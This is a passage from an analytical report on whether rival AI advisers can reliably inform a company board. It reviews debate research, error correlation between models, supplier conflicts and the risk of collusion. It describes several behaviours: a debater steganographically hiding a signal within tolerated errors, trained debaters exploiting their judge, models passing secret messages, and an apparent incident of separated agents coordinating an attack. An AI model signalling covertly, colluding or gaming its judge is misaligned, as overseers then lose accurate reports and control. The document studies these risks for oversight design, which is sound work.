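Even when advisers lead the judge to the correct answer, they may choose what else the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater proves it. But the debater also tries to make the judge blame poor maintenance, by picking evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about why the bridge is unsafe, which the debate was not about.

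The Northgate board could have the same problem. Suppose Northgate won 40 orders improperly, and two managers each approved 20 of them. The board asks for five examples. An adviser with the goal of removing one manager can choose all five from the orders she approved. Every example is genuine, and the board correctly concludes that there was favoritism, but it will probably blame her for most of it, even though the other manager approved just as many of the orders.

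Holland and colleagues prove that this freedom exists even in a strict form of debate. One AI debater works through a long computation and reports, at each step, how likely a particular result is. The other can challenge any report, and the judge then checks the disputed one. The debaters estimate these probabilities from random samples, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The first debater can use that tolerance to signal whether some unrelated fact is true, by reporting slightly high at every step if it is and slightly low if it isn't. Each report would pass the judge's check, even though the reports as a whole lean in one direction and so carry the signal.

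This creates a tradeoff between sending the signal and winning the debate. If each of T reports is off by Δ, the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record reveals nearly everything about the unrelated fact. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the information, but a large error is easy to catch. Below a certain size, the error changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point.

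Holland and colleagues derived this tradeoff mathematically but did not test it on people or AI models. Under their assumptions, the safe error is at most 1/2,400 per report. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million reports. This could matter for a very long computation, but a board briefing is much shorter. An adviser choosing examples for a board also has far more freedom, because it can omit whole facts instead of slightly changing a probability. The proof measures how much the record reveals about the unrelated fact, not how badly the record misleads the judge.

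The proposed remedy is to let the second debater challenge a series of reports as well as a single one. Random errors tend to cancel out over a series while a consistent lean remains, so a check over 100 reports can detect a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single report. Under the proposal's assumptions, a debater with a detectable lean then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest one with a true claim wins at least three times in five. Allowing these challenges makes more work for the judge.

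A board could apply the same idea by asking the rival adviser to look for a pattern in what the first adviser has shown the board over several months. This works only if the rival is not trying to give the board the same impression as the first adviser.

### From a quiz to an organization

In all the debate experiments described here, somebody wrote down the right answer in advance. A board that asks "Is the purchasing division well run?" has no such answer to check against, and there may not be two clear answers for the advisers to defend. If the advisers argue over whether the division is corrupt or honest, the board may miss that it is honest but incompetent.

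A board can manage part of the problem by breaking a vague question into claims that are either true or false. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how someone can accept or reject such a claim after a series of small checks, without understanding how the AI system reached it. Their method excludes statements with no definite truth value. It works best when the person chooses the checks at random, so that the AI system can't prepare for them.

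Suppose the division claims that it handled at least 95 percent of Northgate's orders properly. If the claim is false, a random sample of 59 orders will contain at least one mishandled order more than 95 percent of the time. The directors could compare each sampled order with the original bids.

But people make mistakes too, and Zhang and colleagues' rule rejects a claim if it fails a single check. If the directors misread 1 order in 100, a division with no improper orders would pass all 59 checks only about 55 percent of the time. Adding checks makes it easier to detect false claims, but also makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected by mistake. The board should therefore recheck any order that fails before accusing anybody. Zhang and colleagues have tested their approach only with AI models in the human role.

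In some ways, a board is better placed than the participants in these experiments. Its advisers would have read records that the directors have not, and debate has worked best in that situation. The directors could also demand documents and take weeks over a question, whereas participants in the technology debates had to decide from about 600 words of argument. If the records are reliable, the results with hidden texts may be a better guide to how well a board would judge than the 57.6 percent figure.

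Other differences make the board's task harder. Directors may have chosen the managers they are judging, and people who began with a mistaken belief did worst in the technology debates. The board's advisers might also have had more practice at winning arguments. The debaters in the technology study only followed instructions, but in a separate 2026 study, Wells and colleagues trained debaters against an AI judge. Those debaters became more accurate at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

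The warden experiment is closer to a board's work than a quiz is, because people had to decide with incomplete information. But each scenario was a short exercise, and the researchers had fixed the better option in advance. Some studies that Zhang and colleagues review are also closer to a board's work. In one, discussing graduate admissions with an AI system improved people's decisions. In others, AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws they would have missed, while AI explanations made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. None of these examples involves rival advisers reporting on an organization.

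Researchers could build a more realistic test, with known answers, by simulating a company run by AI agents and hiding several problems in its records, including some that the board has no reason to ask about. Different groups of people would act as the board. One group would get only the company's own report, another would get a neutral AI adviser, and a third would get two rival AI advisers. The researchers would count how many hidden problems each group found and how often it wrongly accused someone.

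## Would rival AI advisers be independent of one another?

A second adviser helps a principal if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong and will say so. Two AI advisers can fail at this even if they come from different companies and compete for the same contract. They may make the same mistakes because their makers trained them in similar ways. They may rely on the same false record, or both may gain by keeping something from the principal. Each problem needs its own remedy, since making an adviser more careful does not correct a false record, and better records do little good if both advisers mislead the principal.

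### Two advisers who are each wrong 10 percent of the time

Suppose the retailer's board asks two AI advisers a series of yes-or-no questions about its purchasing division, and each adviser gets 10 percent of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent of the questions. In general, if each adviser has an error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong on a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of the questions. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent.

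The directors can't see these errors. They see only whether the advisers agree.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Advisers disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

If the two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second adviser is still worth having, because an answer that both give is wrong 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an answer from one adviser alone. But a board that assumed the advisers were independent would expect an error rate of 1.2 percent. It would also see half as many disagreements as independent advisers would produce, and might take the low number as a sign that its advisers were good.

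Adding more advisers doesn't help much when their judgments are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies a standard formula from survey statistics to AI models. Under this formula, *k* advisers with correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of advisers is equivalent to more than 2.

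### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, so their error rates were close to those in the example. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. However, each model made only about 30 errors, and some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against all three models at once.

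The largest studies use multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Such agreement is especially bad for a principal, who could tell that something was wrong if the advisers gave different answers.

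Choosing advisers from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the set of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a maker raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different makers.

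The board therefore faces a tradeoff, since the most accurate advisers also tend to be the least independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were barely correlated with those of small, freely downloadable ones (0.07). But a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok together.

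Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists plausible reasons: companies train on overlapping public text, build models from common bases, and test them on the same benchmarks. Models may also make similar errors because some questions are harder for all of them, but Goel and colleagues found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions.

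Human advisers are not fully independent either. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separate teams of programmers wrote programs that often failed on the same inputs. But people seem to be more varied than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

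### When a different model does help

Different models still catch some of each other's mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of five programs vote on each result. Voting raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

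Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by an AI model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. The difference may be partly because the other company's model was a better reviewer, since two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

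Most of the discouraging results come from majority votes, which a board doesn't have to use. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. If one adviser points to a document that proves another wrong, the directors can read it themselves, however many advisers missed it. Correlated errors do the most damage when the board can't check the answer and has to rely on agreement among its advisers.

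A board can also measure how independent its own advisers are. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing models on a small set of trusted examples, and about 100 were enough to be useful in their experiments. The retailer could use 100 past orders that people have investigated. If two advisers each err 10 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong on four or more of the orders is about 2 percent if their errors are independent and about 80 percent if their errors correlate at 0.5.

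The test should use the kind of question the board will ask. In Kohli's experiment, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' responses drifted on 62 other tasks, found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12). Drift is not quite the same as error, and the model versions may differ, but a board can't assume that a published result for two models applies to purchasing records. It would also have to repeat the test whenever a supplier updated its model.

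### Two honest advisers and one false log

If the purchasing log records an on-time bid as late, two advisers who read it carefully will both tell the board that the division was right to reject the bid, even if their makers trained them in completely different ways.

More accurate advisers make this problem worse in one respect, because their remaining errors are more correlated. Suppose 3 percent of the log's entries on late bids are false, and each adviser misreads 1 percent of entries at random. Both advisers then give the board the same wrong answer on about 2.9 percent of the bids, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.74, even though they read the log independently. If neither adviser ever misread an entry, the correlation would be 1, and they would never disagree about the log.

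Asking advisers to cite their sources does not solve this. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recommends that every claim an AI system makes come with a "receipt", a link to the evidence for it. He gave models from six companies questions about a set of invented financial documents. The models were right 83 to 89 percent of the time when they had only the relevant documents, but 68 to 81 percent when they had to search the whole collection. Receipts would help a director catch many of those mistakes. But the receipt for the rejected bid would link to the false log entry, which matches the adviser's claim.

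The board needs evidence that the purchasing agents did not write. One source is a separate sensor, such as a mail server that records when each bid arrives or a scale that weighs deliveries at the loading dock. Sensors work continuously and cover every order. But somebody has to install them before the dispute begins, and they are separate only if the purchasing agents can't change their settings or edit their records.

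Another way is to compare a sample of log entries with the original bids. A random sample of all orders works poorly if false entries are rare. If 40 of a million orders have false entries, a sample of 100 has only a 0.4 percent chance of including one. The advisers can narrow the search using only the log, by listing the orders that Northgate won after the log recorded a cheaper bid as late. If there are 400 such orders, including all 40 with false entries, a random sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The division must not know in advance which orders the board will check.

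The board could also ask outsiders. A losing bidder has a good reason to produce its copy of the bid. But the loser is an advocate too and might alter the date, so the board should ask several bidders to reply directly to it and compare their answers with the mail server's records. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack partly through this kind of outside evidence.

Finally, people can repeat a random share of the advisers' checks, as engineering colleges did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. They have to go back to the original bids, because rereading the log alone will reveal careless advisers but not false entries.

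The board could give one adviser the log and the other the bidders' copies, and ask both when each bid arrived. A disagreement would point to a possible false entry. Afterward, each adviser should see the other's records, since neither can challenge a claim about documents it hasn't read.

Advisers can also rely on the same flawed standard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that any number of models checking software against one specification will miss a fault in the specification itself. If the purchasing division wrote the definition of a "qualified bid" so that only Northgate could meet it, both advisers could correctly report that every order followed the rules, so someone also has to ask whether the rules make sense.

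### Would the advisers side with each other?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler assumes that any of the AI systems might deceive people if it could. He relies on conditions that make collusion difficult, such as having many different systems with few channels between them. He adds that designers would want most of these conditions anyway, because competing proposals tend to be better, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that doesn't remember earlier cases gives steadier results.

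Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they argue that AI systems smart enough to matter would probably collude. They compare setting AIs against each other to a city of quarreling sociopaths ruled by a few children, who pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

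| Question | Drexler's argument needs | Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| What do the systems want? | Some gain by exposing others | All do better by sharing what people control than by serving people |
| Can they coordinate? | Designers can limit communication | They find ways around the limits |
| Does a defector matter? | One warning can stop the plan | Nobody defects, or the plan survives a warning |
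| Who controls the rewards? | People | The systems can take them |

The evidence on communication favors Yudkowsky and Soares. They point out that current models can already send each other secret messages, even when trained separately. OpenAI also meant to keep its agents apart in July 2026, but they ended up sharing a message board. Drexler could fairly reply that these agents all came from one company and could talk freely once they had found the board, both of which he says make collusion easier. But designers have to create and maintain the conditions that he says make collusion harder, and OpenAI failed to keep its agents separate.

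The same episode shows that having many agents is not enough. Hundreds stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face but didn't prevent it. Drexler's argument requires a plan that fails unless everyone takes part, and a person who will receive a warning and act on it.

There is little direct evidence about the systems' aims, and similar errors do not imply similar aims. But similar errors do weaken Drexler's claim that any one of several critics could disrupt a deception, because all the critics may overlook the same deception. Similar advisers might also mislead a board without agreeing to do so. If each expects the other to write a vague, reassuring report, each can write one without fear of contradiction.

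Yudkowsky and Soares also object more generally that if you can't get one AI to do good work for you, adding more is unlikely to help. This is too strong as a general rule, because two opposed advocates who can prove what they say may inform a legislature well, even if each would rather mislead it. But that result assumes the advocates make no side deals, and whether rival AIs would make them is the point in dispute.

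Much of the disagreement is over who controls the rewards. An adviser that only writes reports for a retailer can't take over the company, and the board can replace it. The board therefore still controls the rewards, and Drexler's precautions are worth taking. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with systems that could seize power. They expect the danger to be greatest when people are close to building a superintelligence that shares human goals, because other AI systems would then be about to lose their last chance to take over. Even systems with very different aims might prefer a share of the gains to nothing. They would still have to trust each other to divide those gains. Human conspiracies often fail at this, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems would manage it easily.

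Experiments on current models can't settle whether rival AI advisers would be independent. They can show that a particular limit on communication fails, but a limit that works today might not work against a much more capable system. A principal can reduce the risk of collusion by giving its advisers no power except to report, so that they would have little to divide if they colluded.

### Who builds the advisers, and who pays them?

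The board's purchasing agents and its advisers may come from the same supplier, which is a problem even if the supplier is honest. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An adviser built on the same model as the purchasing agents would probably be too easily convinced by their reasons for choosing Northgate.

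The supplier may also have a financial reason to prefer good news. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from the purchasing agents and $200,000 from the adviser. The supplier could lose the larger contract if the adviser reported that the agents had been favoring Northgate. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron. A board could follow the rule that Congress then made for auditors and refuse to hire any adviser from the company that supplies the agents.

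This rule leaves few companies to choose from. Sánchez took his six models from the companies he considered the leading makers of closed models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu. If the division runs on OpenAI's models and the board doesn't want to send its records to a Chinese supplier, three of the six are left. A smaller vendor may not be a real alternative, because its product may be built on one of the same models, and the vendor may not disclose this. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The board should at least ask each supplier which underlying model it uses and require notice of any change.

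An adviser from a competing company has a reason to find fault with the purchasing agents, since its maker might win the contract to replace them. This is useful if the adviser has to produce evidence, but the board should expect some exaggerated accusations. The competitors also share an interest in keeping purchasing automated, so the board can't count on any of their advisers to suggest handing it back to people.

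The board could depend less on suppliers by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody else could alter or withdraw it. The small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested were less accurate, answering only about two-thirds of questions correctly when leading models answered about nine in ten of the same questions correctly. Larger open models would presumably do better, but if more accurate models make more similar errors, they would also be less independent of other advisers. The board would need staff to run the model, and few companies would want to pay for this on their own. Several retailers could share the cost, as well as a common set of investigated orders for testing advisers.

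Whichever advisers the board chooses, it should pay them from a budget that the purchasing division doesn't control and tie any bonus to accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did. If the bonus depended on finding misconduct, two rival advisers could both earn it by exaggerating the same weak evidence.
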